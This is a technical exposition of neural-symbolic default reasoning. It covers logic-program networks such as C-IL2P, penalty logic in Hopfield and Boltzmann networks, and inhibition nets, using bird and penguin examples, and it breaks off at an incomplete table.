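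Comparing the network's settled states with and without a rule shows whether the rule removes a conclusion. Suppose an engineer deletes the hidden unit for `ab if penguin` and runs the network again with `bird` and `penguin` still held at 1. The output unit for `ab` receives no input, and with a threshold of 0 its activation is 0, which counts as neither true nor false. The flying rule's hidden unit gets 4.5 − 3.375 = 1.125, which is just enough to keep it on at 0.51, and `flies` settles at 0.82. If the engineer also recalculates the threshold of `ab` for a head with no rules, `ab` turns off instead of staying at 0, and `flies` settles at 0.98. `flies` stays on in both cases. Restoring the deleted unit turns `flies` off, although the flying rule's weights are the same with and without that unit.

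Adding a fact can have the same effect. If only `bird` is on, the network settles with `flies` on. If a user then switches on `penguin`, `flies` stays on for one more pass and then turns off.

The user has to keep `bird` and `penguin` switched on, or enter them as facts, because the network turns off anything that no rule supports. Odense and d'Avila Garcez show this with the rules `c if a` and `c if b` and the fact `a`. Their network starts with `b` and `c` true and `a` false, and it settles with `a` and `c` true and `b` false, because no rule supports `b`.

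Graded units also make it harder to add a rule. In the 1994 network, a new rule doesn't change any existing weights or thresholds. In the graded version, adding `flies if bat and adult and ~injured` raises M to 3, so Amin must exceed 0.5 and the old value is too low. With Amin = 0.6, W must be at least 6.93, so the engineer has to rescale the weights of rules that have nothing to do with bats, including the existing flying rule, whose meaning hasn't changed.

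The system can also handle classical negation by treating `¬flies` as a separate atom. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues give it its own input and output units. If the rules support both `flies` and `¬flies`, the network can turn on both, and whoever reads the output has to notice the contradiction.

### When the network settles

For some programs, the network never settles. Hitzler and colleagues showed that it does settle if the program is strongly determined, meaning that there is a distance between sets of atoms such that each application of T_P shrinks the distance between any two sets by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T_P then has exactly one fixed point, and the network reaches it from any starting state.

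The easiest way to meet the requirement is to avoid loops. A program is acyclic if one can give each atom a whole-number level so that every rule's head is on a higher level than all of its conditions. In the bird program, `bird` and `penguin` can have level 0, `ab` level 1 and `flies` level 2. If two states agree on all atoms below level n, then after one pass they agree on level n too, because atoms on that level depend only on lower ones. If the distance between two states is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the lowest level on which they differ, each pass at least halves it. Level 0 is therefore correct after the first pass, level 1 after the second, and so on.

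Exceptions to exceptions therefore cause no problems as long as they don't form a cycle. A rule that penguins with jetpacks aren't abnormal would add a level and so perhaps another pass. Hitzler and colleagues point out that a long chain, in which each atom depends on the one before, takes the network as many passes as there are atoms in the chain. For such a program, running many units in parallel has no advantage over using an ordinary computer.

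Some loops are harmless. The rule `p if q and p` refers to itself, but if no rule has q as its head, q is off after the first pass and p is off after the second. The guarantee extends beyond acyclic programs to a wider class, called acceptable programs, which includes cases like this. Conversely, if the network reaches the same resting state from every starting state, then a suitable distance exists and the program is strongly determined.

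The rules `a if ~b` and `b if ~a` negate each other, and they fall outside it:

| Atoms on at the start | After 1 pass | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| neither | a and b | neither |
| a | a | a |
| b | b | b |
| a and b | neither | a and b |

The network stays in either of the program's two stable models, {a} and {b}, if it starts there. But if it starts with both atoms off, each rule finds the other atom absent and both come on. Each rule then finds the other atom present and both go off, and this repeats forever. Graded units with W = 4.5 do the same, swinging between about −0.98 and 0.98. The cause is that all units update at the same moment. If they took turns, the first to update would win and the network would settle, but the answer would depend on whose turn came first. The single rule `p if ~p`, which has no stable model, flips on and off from any starting state. (Networks that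 minimise an energy function always settle, but they store rules differently.)

Odense and d'Avila Garcez argue that a network doesn't have to settle into one state to count as encoding a set of rules. They compare it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see first as pointing outwards and then as pointing inwards. A network that alternates between two valid readings could faithfully encode both. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the pair above, because that network alternates between "neither" and "both", which aren't stable models of the program.

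### Rules about every bird

All the rules so far concern a single bird. In an ordinary logic program, the rule `flies(x) if bird(x) and ~ab(x)` would apply to every x. For three birds, an engineer can write the rule out once per bird and use the same construction with three times as many units. But if the program can name infinitely many objects, for example by applying "the mother of" repeatedly, a network with one unit per atom would have to be infinite.

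Hitzler and colleagues get around this by encoding a whole set of atoms as a single real number, for instance by giving each atom its own digit. T_P then becomes a function from numbers to numbers, and if it is continuous, a finite network can approximate it as closely as one likes. T_P is continuous, for example, if every variable in each rule's conditions also occurs in that rule's head. However, the network no longer has a unit for `ab` that anyone could inspect or delete. These results also proved that suitable networks exist without giving a practical way to build them. According to Bader and Hitzler's *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, the first algorithm for doing so came in 2005. *Neural Relational Learning Through Semi-Propositionalization of Bottom Clauses*, by França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez, describes a later system, CILP++, that takes a different approach to first-order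 knowledge.

### What training does to the rules

C-IL2P used smooth units so that the network could learn, but training a network that starts out with rules is an older idea. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik described KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which uses an expert's rules to lay out the initial network, refines it by backpropagation and then extracts rules from the result. Bader and Hitzler describe KBANN's way of encoding rules as similar to C-IL2P's, with more emphasis on learning. C-IL2P added feedback connections so that the same network could also run the program.

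*Neurons and Symbols* (d'Avila Garcez, 2010) says that combining rules with examples has proved more effective than using either alone, especially on noisy real-world data. Its reference for this is the 1994 KBANN paper, which is weak support for such a general claim.

The power-plant study shows more clearly what training is for. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues modelled a small plant with two generators, two transformers and two transmission lines, each with its own alarms. A certain short circuit near the plant sets off three alarms on a line, and the expert knowledge links all three to that fault. But alarms sometimes fail, and a rule that requires all three won't fire when one is missing, even though an operator would still want the diagnosis. They tested the network on 92 single faults and 70 multiple faults, each with an alarm missing, and report that it was right 97% of the time. Its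 error also fell faster during training than that of a network without inserted rules. They don't report the second network's accuracy, so the comparison is evidence that inserted rules speed up learning, but not that they improve diagnosis.

Tolerating a missing alarm is a useful departure from the expert's rule, but backpropagation can just as easily make a harmful one. It adjusts every weight that reduces the error, including those that store an exception. Suppose some of the training records wrongly list penguins as flying, and training weakens the connection from `ab` to the flying rule's hidden unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every other weight stays the same:

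| Weight from `ab` | `flies` for a penguin | `flies` for an ordinary bird |
|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | −0.97 | 0.98 |
| −2 | −0.71 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The network still applies the exception after losing more than half of the weight. At a weight of −1 it gives no clear answer for penguins, and at −0.5 it classifies them as flying. The answer for ordinary birds hardly changes, so a test set with few penguins wouldn't reveal the damage. This makes exceptions more fragile than the rules they qualify, since they affect few examples.

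Training can also create rules. Before training starts, the engineer gives small random values to all the connections that the program left at zero, so that training can strengthen them if doing so fits the data better. If the connection from `penguin` to the flying rule's hidden unit becomes strongly negative, the network has a second exception that bypasses `ab`. Even if someone then deletes the unit for `ab if penguin`, the network still won't classify penguins as flying.

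New connections may undo the guarantee that the network settles. Suppose training strengthens a path from `flies` to `ab`, which amounts to the rule `ab if flies`. For an ordinary bird, `flies` then turns on `ab`, which turns off `flies`. Without `flies`, `ab` turns off too, so `flies` turns back on and the cycle repeats. The engineer inserted an acyclic program, but the guarantee depends on the program the network computes after training. To identify that program, someone has to extract its rules from the weights.

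### Revising the rules instead of the weights

Recent work on theory revision, which uses data to correct imperfect sets of rules, keeps the rules outside the weights. In *Neurosymbolic Theory Revision through Predicate Invention*, Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026) start from an expert's formula and allow only a limited number of edits. Their system, NeTheR, can tighten part of the formula by adding a condition with "and", loosen it by adding an alternative with "or", or remove it.

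In their example the task is to find photographs by Alice or Bob that show a bird or a fish, except that Alice's animals must not be able to fly. The expert knows that birds have hollow bones and fish have gills, and writes:

```
(alice or bob) and (hollow_bones or gills)
```

This formula omits the exception for Alice, and it misses penguins, whose bones aren't hollow. The revised version is:

```
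((alice and ¬hollow_bones) or bob) and (hollow_bones or gills or N)
```

N is what Bocklandt and colleagues call a neural concept, a small neural network that takes the photograph itself as input and outputs a probability. To train it, NeTheR first rewrites the formula's alternatives so that no two can be true at once, then turns the formula into arithmetic, with "and" as multiplication and "or" as addition. In another of their examples, a photograph passes only if two neural concepts both hold. Their probabilities are 0.38 and 0.65, and 0.38 × 0.65 = 0.247, which is below 0.5, so the system rejects the photograph. Because every step is arithmetic, backpropagation can adjust the neural concepts while the formula stays fixed.

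The stricter edit withdraws a conclusion, since a photograph by Alice of a hollow-boned bird no longer satisfies the formula. But the edit uses classical negation, so the result isn't a default rule. The formula needs another edit for every new exception, like the analyst's loan rule with `¬high_debt` written into it.

NeTheR chooses its edits one at a time, preferring those with a high expected gain relative to the uncertainty of the estimate. Bocklandt and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only NeTheR improved significantly on the initial rules in every setting they tried. Another advantage over C-IL2P and KBANN is that an expert can review the edits one by one and reject any that look wrong. The neural concepts are harder to judge because nobody decides in advance what they should mean. N might learn to recognise wings, as Bocklandt and colleagues suggest, but it appears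 in the formula only as "N", so the expert would have to work out from examples what it responds to.

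## How can weights settle conflicts between rules?

In a C-IL2P network, the rule "birds fly" doesn't apply to penguins because someone added the condition `~ab` to it. A second family of encodings omits such conditions and gives each rule a number for its strength. These encodings keep both "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly", even though no penguin can satisfy both. The network then searches for the state that violates the rules least, weighted by their strength.

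### A network that runs downhill

These encodings use symmetric networks, also called Hopfield networks after John Hopfield, who analysed them in 1982. Every connection in a symmetric network carries signals both ways with the same weight. The simplest version uses the same on-or-off threshold units as before, but the units update one at a time in random order, and a unit whose input equals its threshold keeps its current state.

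Hopfield assigned a single number, the energy, to each state of the whole network:

```
E = − (sum of w_ij · s_i · s_j over all pairs of units)
    + (sum of θ_i · s_i over all units)
```

Here s_i is the activation of unit i, θ_i is its threshold, and w_ij is the weight between units i and j. When a unit turns on, the energy changes by the unit's threshold minus its input. The energy falls because a unit turns on only if its input is larger than its threshold. It also falls when a unit turns off. The network has a finite number of states and can never return to one with higher energy, so it must settle and can't flip endlessly as `a if ~b` and `b if ~a` did in the last section.

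The network settles when switching any one unit would no longer lower its energy. This state is a local minimum, but it may not be the global minimum, which is the state with the lowest energy.

### Penalty logic

Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, described what these networks compute in terms of rules. In his penalty logic, each rule is a statement of classical logic with a positive number called its penalty. A state's total penalty is the sum of the penalties of the rules it breaks. A conclusion follows from the evidence if it holds in every state that has the lowest total penalty among those consistent with the evidence.

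In *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory* (2013, first presented in 1994), Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex explain a rule's penalty as a measure of how bad it is to discard that rule. They also allow an infinite penalty, for rules that no state may break. If every penalty is infinite, penalty logic reduces to classical logic.

To turn a rule into part of a network, we write its cost as arithmetic on zeros and ones. The rule "a implies b" with penalty w is broken only when a is 1 and b is 0, so its cost is

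```
w·a·(1 − b)  =  w·a − w·a·b
```

Comparing this with the energy function gives the required connection and threshold. The term −w·a·b corresponds to a connection of weight w between a and b, and the term w·a corresponds to a threshold of w on a (equivalently, a bias of −w). The rule "a implies not b" has a penalty of w·a·b, so it needs only a connection of weight −w between a and b.

Take three rules about birds:

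```
bird → flies          penalty 1
penguin → ¬flies      penalty 3
penguin → bird        penalty 10
```

The network has three units. The connections are +1 between `bird` and `flies`, −3 between `penguin` and `flies`, and +10 between `penguin` and `bird`. The thresholds are 1 for `bird`, 10 for `penguin` and 0 for `flies`. A user enters evidence by holding a unit at 1 while the others update. The table lists every state in which the animal is a bird, a penguin or both.

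| `bird` | `penguin` | `flies` | Rules broken | Cost | Cost without the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | bird → flies | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | bird → flies | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | penguin → ¬flies | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | penguin → bird | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | penguin → ¬flies, penguin → bird | 13 | 10 |

If the evidence is `bird`, the first four rows are possible, and the first has the lowest penalty, so the animal flies. If the evidence is `penguin`, the last four rows are possible. The lowest penalty among them is 1, for the row where the animal is a bird that doesn't fly.

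Without the second rule, `penguin → ¬flies`, the lowest-penalty state for `penguin` is the fourth row, with a penalty of 0, and the penguin flies. Adding the rule therefore removes a conclusion that the other two rules supported. Adding a fact can do the same, since `flies` follows from `bird` but not from `bird` and `penguin` together.

Unlike the rules of a logic program, these rules contain no default negation, so the user doesn't have to enter unknown inputs as 0. The network fills them in. Given only `bird`, it concludes that the animal is not a penguin, because every state in which it is a penguin breaks at least one rule. The rules also work backwards. Given that an animal doesn't fly, the lowest-penalty state is one in which it is neither a bird nor a penguin, whereas in a logic program, `flies if bird and ~ab` doesn't let us conclude anything about birds from `¬flies`.

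### The penguin on the plane

We can add a fourth rule, `penguin and aboard → flies`, with penalty 5, where `aboard` means that the animal is on a plane in the air. We hold `penguin` and `aboard` at 1 and compare the two states in which `bird` is on. If the penguin doesn't fly, the state breaks the bird rule and the new rule, for a total penalty of 1 + 5 = 6. If it flies, the state breaks only `penguin → ¬flies`, for a penalty of 3, so `flies` is again the conclusion. For a penguin with no mention of a plane, the state with the lowest total penalty is still one in which the penguin doesn't fly, with a penalty of 1.

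The new rule needed only a penalty above 2, not 5 or even above 3, because the bird rule also counts in favour of flying.

This rule adds 5 · penguin · aboard · (1 − flies) to the energy, which contains a product of three units. A connection joins only two, so the network needs a hidden unit to represent the triple. Under the conversion from Pinkas used in Blutner's *Neural Networks, Penalty Logic and Optimality Theory* (2009), the hidden unit has a threshold of 25 and a connection of weight 10 to each of `penguin`, `aboard` and `flies`. It comes on only when all three are on, and then lowers the energy by 30 − 25 = 5, as the triple product requires. The remaining term, 5 · penguin · aboard, becomes a connection of −5 between `penguin` and `aboard`.

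Longer rules need more hidden units. Pinkas (1993), in *Representing and Learning Propositional Logic in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, reports that translating a formula into a network takes time and space proportional to the formula's length. A later survey by d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, describes the conversion to pairwise connections as computationally demanding. Both may be right, because the amount of computation depends on whether one translates the formula piece by piece or multiplies out its full energy function first.

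### Reading the rules back

The translation also works in reverse. Pinkas showed that penalty logic can describe every symmetric network, including one that nobody built from rules. In Blutner's version of the recipe, a positive connection becomes the statement that both units are on, a negative one becomes the statement that they are not both on, and the size of the weight becomes the penalty. Applied to the three-rule bird network, with the thresholds treated in the same way, it gives:

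```
bird and flies             penalty 1
¬(penguin and flies)       penalty 3
penguin and bird           penalty 10
¬bird                      penalty 1
¬penguin                   penalty 10
```

A list of rules can describe a network perfectly and still explain it poorly, as this one does. Every state's total penalty is exactly 11 higher under this list than under the original rules, so the lowest-penalty states and all the conclusions are the same. But the list doesn't contain "birds fly", and its first rule, read literally, is that the animal is a flying bird.

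Blutner (2004), in *Nonmonotonic inferences and neural networks*, found a neater correspondence by letting activations run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), with 0 for "unknown". A positive connection between two units then represents the default "one holds if and only if the other does", and a negative connection represents "one holds if and only if the other doesn't". These defaults form a weighted version of David Poole's system, in which a reasoner keeps as many default assumptions as the evidence allows. Blutner proved that the network's inferences match those of the weighted system if the network reaches its lowest-energy state.

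His example has three units, with weights of 0.2 between units 1 and 2, 0.1 between units 1 and 3, and −1 between units 2 and 3. The defaults are that 1 agrees with 2, that 1 agrees with 3, and that 2 disagrees with 3. These can't all hold, so if unit 1 is on, the best state breaks only the weakest default, with unit 2 on and unit 3 at −1. The defaults have no direction because the connections have none. To tell whether the network stores "penguins are birds" or "birds are penguins", one has to examine several weights together.

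### Where the penalties come from

The bird example gives the right answer because its author gave the penguin rule a larger penalty than the bird rule. If the penalties were equal, the two states would tie, and no conclusion would follow about whether penguins fly. If the penguin rule had the smaller penalty, the conclusion would be that penguins fly. Penalty logic does not itself favour the rule with the narrower conditions, so someone has to choose penalties that do.

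The exact penalties often don't matter. In the penguin example, `bird → flies` only needs to have the smallest penalty of the three rules. But the rules' author has to consider every rule involved. If `penguin → bird` had a penalty of only 0.5, the conclusion with the lowest penalty would be that the penguin is not a bird.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues interpret the penalties in terms of probability. If each rule comes from a separate source, the sources fail independently, and a rule from a failed source gives no information, then a penalty of α corresponds to a failure probability of e^(−α). A penalty of 1 means the source fails about 37% of the time, a penalty of 3 about 5%, and a penalty of 10 about 1 time in 22,000. An expert who can estimate how often a rule's source fails can use that estimate to set the rule's penalty.

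The weights can also be learned. Pinkas (1991), in *Representation and Learning of Propositional Knowledge in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, presents a procedure by which a symmetric network learns an unknown formula from examples. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, treat an ordinary layered network, once trained, as a set of weighted default rules. Their weights can be negative. In their example, having a boss counts 100 towards being a typical employee, being young counts −50 and having classes counts −70. Neither Bob nor Tom is young. Bob has a boss but no classes, so he scores 100, while Tom has classes but no boss, so he scores −70. If the weights are learned, nobody has to choose them by hand, but they then depend on the data, which may contain few exceptions such as penguins.

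### Many weak rules against a strong one

Because penalties add up, several weak rules can together outweigh a strong one. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call penalties compensatory for this reason, and contrast them with priorities, where breaking any number of lower-ranked rules is better than breaking one higher-ranked rule.

Repeating a rule can change the conclusion. If the list contains `bird → flies` four times, each with a penalty of 1, a penguin on the ground has a total penalty of 4 and a flying penguin has a penalty of 3, so the conclusion is that penguins fly. In a logic program, a second copy of a rule changes nothing. The difference arises because the probability reading treats each copy as separate evidence, which is reasonable if four observers reported independently but not if three of them copied the first. Merging rules can also change the result. Separate statements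 a and b with penalties 8 and 10 are not equivalent to "a and b" with penalty 18, because a state that breaks only a has a penalty of 8 in the first case and 18 in the second.

Blutner illustrates penalty logic with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and the example also shows why adding penalties can be dangerous. The robot incurs a penalty of 5 for injuring a human, 2 for disobeying an order, and 1 for failing to protect itself. If a man orders the robot to kill his wife, the penalty is 5 for obeying and 2 for disobeying, so the robot disobeys. But suppose three people give the order and the rules include a separate duty to obey each of them, each with a penalty of 2. Disobeying all three then has a total penalty of 6, compared with 5 for killing her, so the robot kills her in the state with the lowest total penalty.

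An infinite penalty on the first law would prevent this, but only if the rules with infinite penalties never contradict one another. If they do, every state has an infinite total penalty, and the finite penalties no longer affect which state is preferred.

Another remedy is to rank the rules, which a network can do with ordinary weights. If the penalties are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each is larger than all the later ones combined, so weaker rules can't outweigh a stronger one, however many there are. Blutner uses such penalties to connect Hopfield networks with Optimality Theory, an approach in linguistics that describes grammar through ranked constraints. One of his examples has four constraints on English vowels. For a vowel made at the front of the mouth with the tongue not high, they determine whether the tongue is low. A low tongue breaks the constraints ranked first, second and third,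 for a total penalty of 0.875. A tongue that isn't low breaks those ranked first, third and fourth, for a total of 0.6875, so the network favors this vowel. Both candidates break three constraints, but only the low vowel breaks the second-ranked one, which carries a larger penalty than the fourth.

But the range of weights grows quickly with the number of ranks. With 20 ranks, the strongest rule needs a weight about half a million times that of the weakest. Inserting a rule between two existing ranks also requires changing other weights, much as adding the bat rule to a C-IL2P network meant rescaling the old ones.

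### Getting stuck

Penalty logic defines its conclusions by the lowest-penalty states, but a Hopfield network is only guaranteed to reach a local minimum. The penguin on the plane shows the difference. If `penguin` and `aboard` are held at 1 and the other units start off, `bird` soon turns on. The unit `flies` receives 1 from `bird` and −3 from `penguin`, so it stays off. The hidden unit receives 10 each from `penguin` and `aboard`, less than its threshold of 25, so it stays off too. No other unit can change, so the network settles on "doesn't fly", at an energy of 6.

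The correct state has an energy of 3, but to reach it both `flies` and the hidden unit must come on. Turning on `flies` first raises the energy to 8, and turning on the hidden unit first raises it to 11, and the network never takes a step upwards. So the rules imply that this penguin flies, while the network built from them gives the opposite answer. (A hidden unit with weights of 5 and a threshold of 10 represents the same rule, and turning it on first would leave the energy at 6. But its input would only equal its threshold, so it would stay off, and the network would still be stuck.)

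Boltzmann machines, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 1983, get out of such traps by adding randomness. A unit turns on with probability

```
1 / (1 + e^(−(input − threshold)/τ))
```

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the stuck `flies` unit still comes on 12% of the time when it updates. The hidden unit then has an input of 30 and almost certainly comes on as well, which holds `flies` in place. In the long run the network spends about 95% of its time in states where the penguin flies. Halving the temperature raises this to 99.8% but cuts the chance of the first step from 12% to 2%, so the network takes longer to escape. The usual compromise is to start hot and cool down slowly.

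Pinkas, in *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks*, describes a trade-off between time and correctness, in which a correct answer becomes more probable as more time is allowed. A general shortcut seems unlikely, because Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues show that penalty logic can express the problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a diagram. Leaving out a point carries a penalty of 1, and including two unconnected points carries an infinite penalty, so the state with the lowest total penalty is the largest such group. This problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Pinkas (1993), in *Logical Interference in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, gives an algorithm that efficiently finds the lowest-energy state for networks with certain patterns of connections, and proves negative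 results for less restricted networks.

### Logical Boltzmann Machines

The most recent work in this line uses restricted Boltzmann machines. These have a layer of visible units for the atoms and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the layers, so the network can update a whole layer at once. *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (2021) introduced a way to store any propositional formula in such a network, and *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives a fuller account with experiments.

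Their method first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, at most one of which can be true at a time. For example, `bird → flies` becomes "not a bird, or a bird that flies". Each alternative gets a hidden unit with weight 1 from the atoms it requires and −1 from the atoms it excludes. The unit's threshold is the number of required atoms minus a constant between 0 and 1. If the constant is 0.5, the unit is the same as a hidden unit in Hölldobler and Kalinke's 1994 network, except that it represents one way of satisfying the formula rather than a rule, and its connections work in both directions. With this constant, any state that satisfies the formula turns on exactly one hidden unit and has an energy of −0.5. The lowest energy any other state can have is 0.

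This design avoids the products of three or more units that make penalty logic awkward, but a single formula stored this way allows no exceptions. If the three bird rules are joined with "and" and stored as one formula, no state with `penguin` on satisfies it, so all such states have the same energy and the network doesn't favour any of them. To draw the right conclusion about penguins, the network needs the rules to stay separate and keep their own strengths. Tran and colleagues allow this by attaching a confidence value to a rule, which they use for optimisation problems where some rules matter more than others.

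They tested reasoning on formulas that require all of M atoms and at least one of N others to be true. The network started from random states and sampled its two layers in turn. They accepted any state whose energy was low enough. Every accepted state satisfied the formula, and given enough samples, the network found all the solutions. With M = 20 and N = 10, this took about 7.5 million samples, compared with about a billion possible states. With M = 30 and N = 10, the number of samples was 0.37% of the number of possible states.

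These percentages make sampling look more efficient than it is. When N is 10, each formula has only 1,023 solutions, which can be listed without a search by making the first M atoms true and then any non-empty selection of the rest. For M = 30, 0.37% of the possible states is still about four billion samples. The experiment confirms that the lowest states are the right ones and that sampling can reach them, but it doesn't show that sampling is a good way to find them.

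In 1993 Pinkas reported that his networks, when run in parallel, outperformed existing algorithms on large random satisfiability problems, but that advantage has not lasted. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that in a preliminary comparison their approach could handle only up to about 100 variables, far fewer than programs designed for logical satisfiability.

The results on learning are more encouraging. Tran and colleagues trained their system on data together with background rules. On five of seven data sets, it learned better than a symbolic learner, an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine and CILP++, the first-order successor of C-IL2P.

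## Can a network that nobody programmed be read as a set of default rules?

Most of the networks discussed so far started from rules that somebody wrote. Pinkas's proof that penalty logic can describe any symmetric network also covers networks whose weights came entirely from training. But it translates the weights directly, and the result can be hard to recognise as rules. Other researchers ignored the individual weights and studied which states a network reaches from which inputs.

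### Conclusions from settled states

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, proposed a definition that needs no rules to begin with. Let A and B be patterns of activation. To find out whether A normally implies B, written A ⇒ B, one does the following:

1. Raise every unit in A to the level the pattern requires, and keep it from falling below that level.
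2. Let the network run until it settles.
3. Accept A ⇒ B if every unit is at least as active in the settled state as it is in B.

Without the restriction in step 1, the network could settle in a state that no longer contains A. The definition also applies only to networks that settle. To show that a network settles, Balkenius and Gärdenfors rely on a 1983 theorem by Cohen and Grossberg, which covers Hopfield networks and several other symmetric designs.

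Their first example has four units. Unit 2 excites unit 3, and unit 4 inhibits unit 3 more strongly. If a user turns on units 1 and 2, unit 3 comes on too, but if the user also turns on unit 4, unit 3 stays off. Adding unit 4 to the input therefore removes the conclusion that unit 3 is on, although nobody wrote a rule with an exception.

### The laws of default inference

A relation that can lose conclusions could still be orderly. In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor published a set of laws that a reasonable relation of "normally implies" should obey. The most important are these:

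| Law | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇒ A | Birds are normally birds. |
| Cut | If A ⇒ B and (A and B) ⇒ C, then A ⇒ C | If birds normally have wings, and birds with wings normally fly, then birds normally fly. |
| Cautious monotony | If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then (A and B) ⇒ C | If birds normally have wings, and birds normally fly, then birds with wings normally fly. |
| Or | If A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then (A or B) ⇒ C | If people with a cold normally stay at home, and so do people with flu, then people with a cold or flu normally stay at home. |

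Two more laws let a reasoner replace a premise with an equivalent one and a conclusion with anything that logically follows from it.

Cautious monotony lets us add a condition to A and keep our earlier conclusions, provided the condition already follows from A. Full monotony would let us add any condition, so "birds normally fly" would also apply to penguins. Under Cut, adding a condition that already follows from A gives no new conclusions. Together, the two laws mean that a reasoner can use an established conclusion as a premise without changing what else follows.

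Reflexivity holds for the 1991 networks by definition, because step 1 keeps A active. Cut and cautious monotony can both fail. Balkenius and Gärdenfors give an example with four units and these symmetric connections:

| Units | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 |
| 1 and 4 | +2 |
| 3 and 4 | +3 |
| 2 and 3 | −10 |

Suppose each unit's activation rises gradually, at a rate that depends on its input. If a user turns on only unit 1, units 2 and 4 start to rise immediately. Unit 3 gets its excitation through unit 4, and unit 2 is already inhibiting it when that excitation arrives. The network settles with units 1, 2 and 4 on.

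If the user turns on units 1 and 4 together, unit 3 immediately receives an input of 3, while unit 2 receives only 1. Unit 3 rises faster and shuts unit 2 off. Unit 4 was already a conclusion from unit 1, but adding it to the input removed another conclusion, unit 2, which violates cautious monotony. It also added a new conclusion, unit 3, which violates cut. This happens because whichever of units 2 and 3 gets a head start keeps the other off.

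Balkenius and Gärdenfors found no such failures in simulations of networks with "shunting", a rule taken from models of biological neurons. Excitation has less effect the more active a unit already is, and inhibition has less effect the less active it is. With total excitation E and total inhibition I, the unit settles at E / (E + I). Inhibition can therefore weaken the effect of an excitatory input but can't cancel it. With shunting, the network above reached the same resting state from unit 1, from unit 4 and from both together. This is good evidence that the networks they simulated obey the two laws, but they didn't prove that every shunting network does.

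Balkenius and Gärdenfors show that the "or" law fails too. In their counterexample, units 1 and 3 each excite unit 4 more strongly than unit 2 inhibits it. Pattern A consists of units 1 and 2, and pattern B of units 2 and 3, so either pattern turns on unit 4. But they define "A or B" as the part the two patterns share, which here is only unit 2. Unit 2 alone inhibits unit 4, so "A or B" does not turn it on.

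This definition of "or" may be at fault. A doctor who knows that a patient has a cold or flu knows that the patient has the symptoms the two illnesses share, and also the remaining symptoms of one or the other. The shared pattern leaves out the information about the remaining symptoms.

### Connections that block other connections

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb obtained exact results by simplifying the networks. He introduced inhibition nets in 2001 and extended his results in a later paper, *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*. Each node in an inhibition net is on or off, and the connections have no weights. An excitatory connection leads from one node to another. An inhibitory connection leads from a node to an excitatory connection and blocks it while that node is on. A node is on if the input turns it on, or if some node that is on has an unblocked excitatory connection to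 it.

In an example network with three nodes, node 1 excites node 2, and node 3 blocks that connection. If node 1 is the only input, the network settles with nodes 1 and 2 on, but if node 3 is also an input, node 2 stays off.

One could label the nodes "bird", "flies" and "penguin", and the net would then carry out the logic program rule `flies if bird and ~penguin`. Leitgeb proves that inhibition nets without cycles correspond in this way to logic programs without cycles. But such labels give no meaning to "not" or "or", so he assigns statements to patterns of nodes instead. His proofs suggest a helpful way to think about the patterns, in which each node stands for a kind of animal and is on when that kind has been ruled out:

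| Node | What it rules out when it is on |
|---|---|
| 1 | animals that aren't birds |
| 2 | penguins, which don't fly |
| 3 | other birds, which fly |

Suppose for simplicity that only birds fly. Node 1 stands for animals that aren't birds, node 2 for penguins, and node 3 for birds that fly. The pattern for a statement contains the nodes for the kinds of animal it rules out, so "it is a bird" is node 1, "it flies" is nodes 1 and 2, "it is a penguin" is nodes 1 and 3, and "it doesn't fly" is node 3. The pattern for "A and B" contains every node in either pattern, and the pattern for "A or B" contains only the nodes in both. A statement follows if the settled state contains its whole pattern.

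When a user enters "it is a bird", node 1 turns on node 2, which produces the pattern for "it flies". When the user enters "it is a penguin", node 3 blocks the connection between nodes 1 and 2, so node 2 stays off. The settled state contains node 3, the pattern for "it doesn't fly".

This net obeys both cautious monotony and cut. Suppose it has settled and the user then adds an input for a node that is already on. No other node receives a different signal, so the net stays as it is. Since each input leads to only one settled state, this must also be the settled state for the larger input. The net therefore loses no conclusions, as cautious monotony requires, and gains none, as cut requires.

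The net doesn't obey "or", however. From "it is a bird" it reaches "it is not a penguin", which is node 2. From "it is not a penguin" it trivially reaches the same statement. By the "or" law, "it is a bird or not a penguin" should lead there too. But the two patterns, node 1 and node 2, have nothing in common, so the input is empty and no node comes on. (Leitgeb describes a four-node version of this net as one that obeys "or", but it fails the same test.)

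A small change fixes this. Inhibition nets have an extra node, the bias node, that is always on. If the bias node, rather than node 1, excites node 2, and node 3 still blocks the connection, then node 2 is on unless node 3 is. The conclusions about birds and penguins don't change, but now the net rules out penguins even without any input, as "or" requires.

In the original net, turning on node 1 turned on node 2. In the repaired net, an input can turn other nodes off but never on. Leitgeb calls a set of nodes with this property antitone, and he proves that it is what "or" requires. His main theorem matches five classes of nets to five systems of laws:

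| Nets | System | Laws |
|---|---|---|
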